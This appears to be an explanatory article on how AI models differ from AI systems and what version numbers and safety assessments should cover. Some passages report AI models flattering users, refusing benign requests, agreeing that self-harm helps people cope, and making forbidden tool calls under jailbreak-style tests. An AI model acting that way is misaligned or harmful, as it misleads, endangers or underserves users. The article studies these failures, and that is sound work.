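# Model or System: What Should Carry the Version Number and the Safety Assessment of an AI Product

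## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system?

An AI model is a large set of numbers, together with the recipe for computing with them, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An AI system is the whole product that people use, which includes one or more models, the instructions that the company adds to each conversation, the filters, the search tool and the app itself. People who open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are using systems. In everyday speech, though, both the public and the companies call these products "models". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that providers often bundle a bare model with safety filters and added instructions, and call the package a "model".

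The distinction between a model and a system matters because the parts of a system can change separately. A company can rewrite the added instructions or tighten a filter at any time without changing the model, and users may then get different answers from a product with the same name. This raises the question of what the product's version number should identify and what its safety test should cover.

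### Where the model ends

Training sets the numbers in a model, which are called weights or parameters. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes them as a store of statistical relationships that are learned from the training data and guide a generation process that is often probabilistic. After training, the weights are read-only. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives an example in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). If a programmer pastes in the manual for a brand-new software library, the manual affects the answer to that request, but the model does not retain it afterwards. A snapshot is a saved, fixed state of the weights.

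The configuration is everything in an AI system other than the model, as it stands at a given moment. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI system as software with both AI components, chiefly the model, and non-AI components such as the user interface. In its example, testing a self-driving car's object recognition model for parking does not establish that the car is safe, because the car also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) similarly describes the model as the "core engine" and the system as the complete product around it, which can be anything from a simple question-and-answer chatbot to a network of agents that plan and act with little supervision.

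These descriptions are fine for most purposes but leave the edge blurry. Sun and colleagues, who reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, offer a sharper test: a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, and the architecture that tells a computer how to use those parameters comes along with them. A stored set of instructions fails this test, and so does a database that the system searches for facts. A small trained add-on that adjusts the behavior of a frozen model passes. Filters are awkward, because some are hand-written rules and others are trained programs with parameters of their own. Sun and colleagues mark them as part of the model "in some cases" when they go through the components, yet treat them as parts of the system when they turn to regulation. (Legislators have drawn the line in their own ways.)

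A surface is a place where people reach a system, such as a web app, a coding tool, or an API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. The model someone gets can depend on the surface. Notebookcheck reported that in September 2026, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in the Work and Codex parts of the product, but nothing above GPT-5.6 Sol in the ordinary chat window.

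### One request, step by step

Suppose somebody opens a chat app and asks whether to pack a coat for Lisbon on Saturday. The provider, the developer and the user each have some control over what happens next. The provider runs the model and usually trained it. The developer is an outside programmer who builds a product on the model through the API. Products differ in the exact order of the steps that follow.

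The app first puts a system prompt in front of the question. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) defines a system prompt as higher-priority instructions that the user typically does not see. In a provider's own app, the provider writes it. Anthropic, for instance, publishes the one that *Claude Fable 5* uses on claude.ai and in the Claude apps. A developer who uses the same model through the API writes a different one. The system prompt is text, so rewriting it does not change the model's weights.

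The software that assembles the model's input is called the harness, or scaffold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it combines the user's message with the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any open files, and sends them as one request. Some harnesses can also change the instructions between calls in the same session. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), rebuilds its system prompt from sections that load only under certain conditions, and uses a shorter version for planning than for acting. The provider or developer who maintains the harness can change all this without retraining the model.

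The system also includes settings that are outside the model's weights, such as effort and temperature. In the Claude app, users can pick an effort level from a menu, as Anthropic explains in *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, and a change made mid-conversation takes effect from the next response. The provider chooses the default, and a company's administrator can remove options. Developers set effort on each request or accept the default. The effort level is an input sent with the prompt, and the model learned in training how to behave at each level, so the same frozen weights read more files and check more of their work when the setting is high. In one illustration by Anthropic, the high-effort path produces roughly seven times as much text as the low-effort one. Temperature affects how the system picks among likely words.

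The request may then go through a safeguard classifier, a separate detector that can block it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists several Claude models with such classifiers, and for Claude Fable 5 the policy areas include offensive cybersecurity and biological lab methods. A question about coats passes. The provider decides what its classifiers block, and a developer can add more filters that run before them. Retraining a classifier changes the system but not the model that generates the answer.

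The system next needs a model to handle the request. This is the only step that can change which weights are used, and it does so by switching between frozen sets of weights without editing them. In the Claude app, the user picks the model by name. In other products, a component called a router chooses it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 at its August 2025 launch as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit cues such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from users, including when they switched models by hand. After a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions handled the requests, so the same question could go to different weights in the evening than in the morning. ChatGPT users can turn off automatic selection,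 which TechRadar found was on by default.

A related arrangement, fallback, sends a request to a second model when the first is unavailable or a classifier has blocked the request. For Claude Fable 5, developers can have the API retry the request automatically or write the retry code themselves. Either way, the second model generates the answer without using the first model's weights.

The chosen model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and the calculation runs again with that token added, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the weights. Some tokens may form a tool call, a structured block that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, those might be a weather service and "Lisbon, Saturday". The harness runs the tool and adds the forecast to the model's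 input, and the model continues from there. The provider chooses the tools in its own app and may let users switch some off, while developers supply their own through the API. None of this changes the weights, but the answer now depends on a weather service that may be outside both the provider's and the developer's control.

Screening can continue while the model writes its answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that stop a response partway through. AWS, the Amazon cloud service that resells Claude, charges nothing for a request blocked before the model starts, but charges for the tokens already written if the response is blocked midway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that systems with filters and monitors around safety-trained models are increasingly common, but that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

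A user who receives a refusal may not know whether the model declined because of its training or a separate classifier intervened. Xia, Zhu and colleagues distinguish these as in-model and outside-model guardrails. Anthropic's API reports both as a "refusal", with an extra field that identifies the classifier if there was one. The source of an unwarranted refusal affects how it can be fixed. The provider can adjust a classifier without altering the model, but a refusal learned in training is encoded in the model's weights, so overcoming it requires changing the input or training the model further.

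Last, the app displays the result, and the provider decides what to show, again without any change to the weights. The Claude app, for example, shows a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and cuts the summary short when Anthropic's safety systems detect material that could help someone do harm.

### Behavior as a probability

Because the system picks tokens partly by chance, the same question can get different answers under identical conditions. Behavior is therefore a distribution over possible outputs, which one can write as

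P(y | x, w, c)

or the chance of output y, given input x, weights w and configuration c. For plain text generation it is a product: the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the answer.

The other parts of the system fit in without much trouble. Suppose that a router sends input x to model 1 with probability r(x) and otherwise to model 2. Then

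P(y | x, w, c) = r(x) · P(y | x, w₁, c) + (1 − r(x)) · P(y | x, w₂, c)

where w stands for both sets of weights and the router belongs to c. A provider that adjusts r changes the left-hand side while w₁ and w₂ stay exactly as they were. An output filter works differently. It takes all the probability that the model gave to forbidden answers and moves it to the refusal notice. The filter's own parameters, if it has any, also go under c, since w is reserved for the models that write answers.

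Nobody can determine this distribution by inspecting a large model's weights, so testers estimate it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes holding the conditions fixed, running the same task many times through the API and tallying the responses. The tally applies only to one pair of w and c. Suppose a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy in 1 conversation out of 50. The shop then connects it to the real policy document, and the rate falls to 1 in 500. The weights are the same in both cases, so neither figure is the rate for the model alone.

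A model name usually fixes w at most. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID refers to one snapshot for as long as the ID exists, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change, occasionally with small effects on behavior. (Anthropic also promises there not to update the "configuration" of an existing ID, so that word must mean something narrower than c.) Names in consumer products can fix less. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT covered several sets of weights at once, so the name alone did not identify which set had produced an answer.

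### Identifying and assessing

A version number identifies a model or system. Two people who quote the same number should be talking about the same thing, and a developer whose product suddenly breaks should be able to check whether anything it depends on has changed. The number doesn't indicate quality. A safety assessment sets out what someone has shown about the model or system, with which tests and for what use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes the use in its definition of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model or system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context".

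For identification, the natural unit is the exact pair of w and c, or as near to it as anyone can record. Record-keeping is cheap, and even a corrected comma in the system prompt can have a new number. Assessment at that grain is hopeless, because the testers would have to start again after each comma. What they can reasonably aim for is a claim about a range of configurations. If H is the set of harmful outputs and C the range, the claim is that

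P(y in H | x, w, c) ≤ ε for every c in C

for inputs of some stated kind and some small bound ε. A claim like this survives the comma. It lapses when the product leaves C, for example because someone removes a classifier on which the result depended. A number that tracked only the weights would miss that removal altogether, and the case is a real one: in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with the same capabilities and with safety classifiers on the first only.

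The assessment may also need to cover things outside w and c, such as who is using the system and for what, because what counts as a serious failure depends on them. Singapore AISI points out that a false statement from a general-purpose model might be an invented historical fact, while one from a customer-service chatbot might be an invented refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might process the wrong refund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Validation probably cannot be done with the weights alone.

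Another obstacle is practical, since often no single party can see all of c. Xia, Zhu and colleagues distinguish the producer of a model, the provider of a product and the organization that deploys it, and complain that producers' internal evaluations tend to leave out the deployers. A shop that builds a chatbot through an API knows its own system prompt and documents but may never hear that the provider has retrained a classifier. The provider knows about the classifier but cannot see the filters on the shop's own servers. Each can assign a version number to its own part and test it, but doing the same for the whole chatbot would require information from both.

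## How much can behavior change while the weights stay the same?

Changing only the configuration can move a safety score by tens of percentage points, have almost no effect, or worsen what it was meant to improve. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has explained two accidental declines in Claude's quality and publishes some of its safety results both with and without its own system prompt. Outside researchers have also run experiments in which only the system prompt differs.

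### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026, Claude Code users began complaining that it had gotten worse. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents. Developers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected, which is the best reason to think the weights did not cause the problem.

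The earliest change was to the effort setting. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high, and for some users the model reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium, so the model reasoned less before answering, with the same weights. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and, after complaints, added a startup notice and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic returned the default to high and called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

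On March 26 Anthropic began clearing the model's old reasoning from the conversation history once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. During a long coding task, the harness normally keeps this reasoning so that each new request includes the reasons for previous edits. The API also caches the processed history, which makes the next request cheaper, but deletes the cache after a period of inactivity. A returning user would therefore have to pay for the whole history again, so Anthropic shortened it by removing the old reasoning.

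A bug repeated the clearing of earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and make odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

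These idle sessions are routine for some people, though Anthropic described them as a corner case. The developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open as he wrote and estimated that he spent more time in stale sessions than in fresh ones, in a blog note that shares its title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, with Anthropic's post.

On April 16, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt. Because the new model tends to be wordy, the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablations) and used a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on April 20.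 Anthropic says wordiness makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so a word limit could plausibly make it somewhat worse at them.

The 3% figure is weak evidence because Anthropic did not name the test, give a margin of error, or say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Anthropic also attributes the drop to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so the line alone may have had a different effect.

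The timing made these problems look like a general decline. A user who had manually set effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until mid-April. Another user of the same model could have had trouble from early March, more trouble from March 26, a good week after April 10, and then trouble again. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got the new weights and the new prompt line together and could not tell their effects apart. User feedback looked to Anthropic like broad, inconsistent degradation, which the company could not at first distinguish from the usual complaints. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong.

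Anthropic's internal tests had caught the effect of only the effort setting. They showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and Anthropic judged the loss worth the shorter wait. Human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and everyday use by staff all missed the caching bug because it appeared only in stale sessions. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the people looking for it. One of them, a change in how the app displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using builds with features under test instead of the public version. Confirming the cause took more than a week. The original set of tests for the prompt line was too narrow to show the drop.

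Anthropic promised tighter controls, above all on the system prompt. It will run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and confine instructions meant for one model to that model. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Any change that might come at the expense of intelligence will go through a trial period, wider testing and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public build. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. It has evidence that this helps, because Opus 4.7 found the caching bug in the original code change when given the relevant repositories, although Opus 4.6 did not.

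InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who asked Anthropic to at least tell people when the system prompt changes, since its published benchmarks may have been run with an older one. Anthropic promised to explain product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub, which falls short of announcing every prompt change.

Outsiders reported much larger declines than 3%. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality by tracking defects, security issues and completed tasks. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude shifted from researching the code first to editing first. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because the 3% concerns one change to the prompt, while the outside figures cover everything that happened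 to those users over a period. But nobody can say how much of the 47% came from the three changes. People's tasks vary from week to week, and users also reported that Claude Code handed work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which would mean different weights.

### Faults in the serving infrastructure

Behavior can also change because of the systems that run the model, even when no one edits a prompt or any setting visible to users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes one such case. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality of answers from each. In August and early September 2025, three bugs kept it from meeting that aim.

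From August 5, the most widespread bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers made this misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Customers using the same model at the same time also faced very different odds depending on the platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

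On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers, and they occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

One bug affected how the system picks each token. The system first discards very unlikely candidates. On TPUs the probabilities are spread over many chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the highest ones. Under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If the model gives the right token a 90% chance and the system drops it, the system picks from the tokens that share the remaining 10%. The output is then wrong even though the weights, w in P(y | x, w, c), have not changed.

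Engineers had seen a related problem in December 2024, when the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature zero. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, unaware that it had been masking the deeper fault. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

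The company's tests also missed this decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its production systems. Users still ran into the Claude Code problems the following spring before the company caught them, though those problems came from the harness and the settings, a layer above the servers.

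Anthropic's percentages for 2025 show the share of requests exposed to a fault. They do not measure how much worse the answers were, so they can't be compared with a test score.

### Fable 5 with and without the claude.ai prompt

Anthropic's safety tests come closer to a controlled comparison. The *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives many of Fable 5's results both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with a nearly final version of the launch prompt. In a single-turn test, the model answers one message. In a multi-turn test, another Claude model plays a user, following a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts, and the conversation passes only if Fable 5 behaves appropriately throughout.

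| Test of Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless responses | 96.94% (±0.21) | 98.51% (±0.14) |
| Benign requests: refusals | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.49% (±0.07) |
| Child safety, harmful requests: harmless responses | 100% | 100% |
| Child safety, benign requests: refusals | 0.00% | 0.12% (±0.15) |
| Child safety, multi-turn: appropriate responses | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
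| Self-harm, risky requests: harmless responses | 99.34% (±0.30) | 99.95% (±0.09) |
| Self-harm, benign requests: refusals | 0.00% | 0.45% (±0.34) |
| Self-harm, multi-turn: appropriate responses | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |

The gap in long conversations about suicide and self-harm is much larger than the others. The intervals around it are wide, and a margin of 14 points is about what 50 independent conversations would give. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 38 points, which has a margin of 15 points if the reported margins are independent 95% intervals. Mythos 5, with the same weights and no system prompt, scored 54%, which suggests that a second run changes the result by a few points.

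On the general test of harmful requests, the claude.ai version cut failures from 3.06% to 1.49%. It also refused more requests it should have answered, about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. Refusals of harmless questions about self-harm rose too, but the rise for child safety is within the margin of error.

The same tables show that the claude.ai setup does not always help other models. In the multi-turn child-safety test, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 89% to 96% on claude.ai, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 92% (±3) to 85% (±4). Sonnet 4.6 also refused more benign requests with the claude.ai setup (0.91%) than without it (0.40%).

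The two columns for Fable 5 differ in more than the prompt. On claude.ai, its classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8 were also active, so some answers may have come from other weights. That probably matters little for self-harm, which is not among the topics that trigger the fallback. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 provided stronger evidence by repeating the comparison on the new model without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. The share of appropriate responses in the self-harm conversations rose from 60% (±14) without a system prompt to 94% (±7) on claude.ai.

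A more serious reservation is that Anthropic wrote the prompt with these faults in mind. Before the June release, its experts had noticed that the model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. It also offered diagnoses that the user had not mentioned and sometimes endorsed avoiding professional help. Anthropic edited the claude.ai prompt to address each behavior, and the 96% is the score after the edit. It did the same before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July and reported a rise from 69% (±9) to 90% (±9). These gains show how far a prompt can correct known faults, but they are a poor guide to faults that nobody has spotted or to the effect of an ordinary prompt written for another purpose.

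Anthropic found that the system prompt had less effect on one known fault than on the other behaviors. Fable 5's underlying model sometimes agreed with users that self-harm is an effective way to cope, and Anthropic is considering a remedy in training. The tendency was still present in September. Anthropic added another instruction against it to the Fable 5.1 prompt, with partial success.

### Experiments that vary only the prompt

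Outside researchers can't edit the claude.ai prompt, but they can write their own system prompts and send the same requests under each one. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) did this with six models working as agents in settings such as a pharmaceutical firm or a school. Each agent had mock tools that could reach sensitive data, and the user tried to get forbidden data, often with a known jailbreak. Each setting had a base system prompt, which was used in three versions. One added nothing, one added a few sentences telling the model to check that an action was authorized, and one told it to call tools proactively. Cartagena and Teixeira counted the runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. Each figure is based on about 756 runs.

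| Model | No addition | Safety wording | Tool-encouraging wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences shifted GPT-5.2's share of safe runs across a range of 57 percentage points and Claude's across 21. The safety wording helped every model. Encouraging tool use hurt five models but made DeepSeek look much safer, because DeepSeek responded by using its tools less. It made no tool calls in 35% of runs, up from 7%, and so could not make a forbidden call in those runs. Among the runs where it did use a tool, the safe share varied only between 14% and 22%. An engineer who had tested that wording only on the other five models would have wrongly expected it to lower DeepSeek's safe share too.

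Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the statistical tests somewhat overstate significance. When Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one run per scenario, the improvement from the safety wording remained significant for all six models.

A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at recognizing danger, or only that it has become quicker to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two possibilities in 13 models. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, among them answering, refusing and asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity and in several wordings, and kept the user's requests fixed. For the analysis they borrowed signal detection theory from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share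 of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

k = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion k is the threshold for refusing, so a lower k means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

The prompts mostly changed k. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the study's average, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions also lowered k, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit ones with a rule for doubtful cases, while d′ barely changed (2.36 against 2.41). d′ depended much more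 on the choice of model. On a 0-to-1 measure of how much variation a factor explains after accounting for the others, the model scored 0.91 and the prompt's priority (answering or refusing) scored 0.08.

Fable 5's results on single requests look similar, with fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals. The gain in self-harm conversations differs because much of it came from changing what the model says to someone in distress. Gupta and Tanwisuth also saw prompts change behavior unrelated to refusal. The share of responses that asked for clarification rose from 32% to 47% when the prompt called for it.

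The response labels call for some caution because a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned them, and a person who checked 105 agreed with only 69%. In the refusal analysis, the three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt. Each prompt also set one priority, whereas a real prompt sets dozens.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared how system prompts change the internal calculations of 17 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona and format changed these calculations deeply, while safety instructions barely changed them. Deeper changes were associated with larger effects on behavior (a correlation of 0.76). This would fit the Claude Code episode, in which a seemingly harmless rule about length did more damage than anyone expected. It is harder to reconcile with Cartagena and Teixeira's results, in which safety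 wording moved every model by at least 15 points. The two studies used different models and wordings, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Neither study is enough to conclude that safety prompts in general are strong or weak.

### How common such changes are

The evidence so far shows that large shifts happen and that their direction can surprise the people who cause them, but it does not show how often such shifts occur. Both of Anthropic's postmortems began with complaints that the company could no longer dismiss, so the record would miss smaller declines, declines on little-used surfaces, and changes that made a product better. Companies that publish less may have just as many incidents. The experiments have the opposite bias, because researchers choose sharply different prompts in order to see an effect, while a provider editing its own prompt will usually change much less.

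Providers keep editing system prompts after a model's release. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published system prompt for the model released in July, is dated November 9 and mentions a later model, Claude Fable 5.2. But the number of edits doesn't show how much behavior changed, and published scores don't settle the question either. In July, Anthropic still reported Fable 5's June score of 96% for self-harm conversations on claude.ai. In September it reported 100%, and Fable 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests on claude.ai had risen from 98.51% to 99.54%. The scores without a system prompt were the same as in June. Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates", but a new prompt or running the test without the production safeguards could also have caused them, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

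To estimate how often a configuration change matters, someone would have to list every change made over some period, including the harmless ones, and test the product before and after each. Anthropic's promise to test every edit to Claude Code's system prompt would produce much of that record for one product, if the company keeps the results and shares them.

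## What do today's version numbers identify?

Someone who wants to know whether an AI product has changed can check the model name in the API, extra fields in each response, the app's version number and, for a few products, a published system prompt with a date. The best of these labels identify a fixed set of weights, though some model names don't even do that. None of them identifies the whole configuration.

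### Model names in the API

A dated name is the most familiar way to pin a model. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` refers to a snapshot that Anthropic dated September 29, 2025. Anthropic promised in *Choosing a model* that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and would not change. An alias, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, is a shorter name that the provider can point to a different snapshot later. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so it advised developers to use dated names in finished products.

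Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation in February 2026. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is the full name of one fixed snapshot, but it has the same form as the alias `claude-sonnet-4-5`, so developers have to know when the policy changed to tell a snapshot name from an alias. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the undated names move to the latest version. One snapshot can also have different names on different platforms. Claude Opus 4.6 is `claude-opus-4-6` on Anthropic's own API and `anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1` on Amazon Bedrock.

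These names pin only the weights, so Anthropic tells developers that if a model's behavior changes while its name stays the same, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure around the model. The name helps developers rule out new weights, but they still don't know what changed.

OpenAI has also moved toward undated names. Its *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version" so that performance and behavior stay consistent, and the only snapshot it lists is `gpt-6-astra`. But OpenAI sometimes repairs a model without renaming it. The company's *Changelog* records that on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. It recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. In March, it had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 and told developers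 they didn't need to do anything.

Both fixes concerned the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers the model can use. An encoder usually has its own trained weights, so OpenAI may have changed some of them or only the code around them. A February entry is clearer because OpenAI stated that the weights were unchanged when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers.

The `chat-latest` alias is meant to point to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, so that developers can try it. OpenAI released the alias on May 5, 2026 and announced five more versions by November 24. In those announcements, it did not name a dated snapshot for developers who preferred the previous version. OpenAI did give the old model's dated name in January, when it moved the `gpt-realtime-mini` alias to a newer voice model.

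Google divides its Gemini names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It says stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. A "latest" alias switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

Even a date in a Google model name has not always fixed the weights. In May 2025, Google announced that the name of its March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro now pointed to the May 6 version. A developer who quoted the announcement in the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) found on May 7 that the free version still seemed to be the old one, and the `modelVersion` field in its responses still gave the March date. In another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the answers had become worse, and a reply said that Google had since redirected the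 May 6 name too.

### Fingerprints and other version numbers

OpenAI once offered an identifier for the backend part of its configuration. From November 2023, API responses could include a `system_fingerprint`, a short code for the backend configuration running the model. Developers used it with the `seed` setting, which let them request the same random choices each time. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* said that if the seed, request settings and fingerprint all matched, the outputs would mostly be identical. A new fingerprint was meant to alert developers to a backend change.

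One model could have several fingerprints at once. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reports that four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo` returned one code three times and another once. Four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` returned the same two codes in the same proportion. OpenAI was probably running two backend configurations side by side. If so, the codes accurately identified the configurations but were a poor way to detect updates, because a request that returned a new code might just have reached a different group of servers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, and its sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra has no fingerprint.

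OpenAI is also withdrawing a way to version prompts. From June 2025, developers could store a prompt on its platform and refer to it by an ID and an optional version number, but the company deprecated this feature a year later. In November 2026, it introduced names for some whole configurations, such as `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`, which combines GPT-6.2 Astra with a harness for clinical questions. This configuration searches the web using a dedicated index of medical sources. Developers can tell from the name that the harness is different, but the name doesn't include a version number for the harness or the index, and the index will presumably change as medical sources do.

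Other version numbers identify software around the model. The "v1" in `v1/agents`, part of the address of OpenAI's Agents API, is the version of the interface. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI changed the default way this API condenses long conversations, and the address stayed the same.

An app's version number identifies the program installed on a phone or computer. In a chat app, the model, its classifiers and usually the system prompt are on the provider's servers, so the provider can change them without an app update. An app update might also change only a menu. The number is more informative for a coding tool whose harness runs on the user's machine. Even then, the provider may run experiments that affect only some users, like those that hid the caching bug in Claude Code from Anthropic's engineers.

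### Names and weights

One name can refer to different weights from one day to the next. In late April 2025, OpenAI put a newly trained version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT under the existing name, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI, while preparing to restore the earlier version, edited the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", in OpenAI's words. In about a week, "GPT-4o" referred to the old weights, then the new weights, then the new weights with a different prompt, and then the old weights again.

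Two names can also share weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. Anthropic offers Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software. The separate names help developers, because Anthropic tells those who use Fable 5 to prepare for refusals from its classifiers, which Mythos 5 does not have. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release, and its *Migration guide* lists access and classifiers among the differences between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

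In these names, the number refers to the weights and the word "Fable" or "Mythos" refers to the safeguards, but not to a particular version of them. Two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had changed how Fable 5's safeguards handled requests about developing frontier AI models. On August 6, it updated the biology classifier on its own platform and apps, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. So for a time, the same name could refer to different classifiers on different platforms.

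| Name | Weights | Rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
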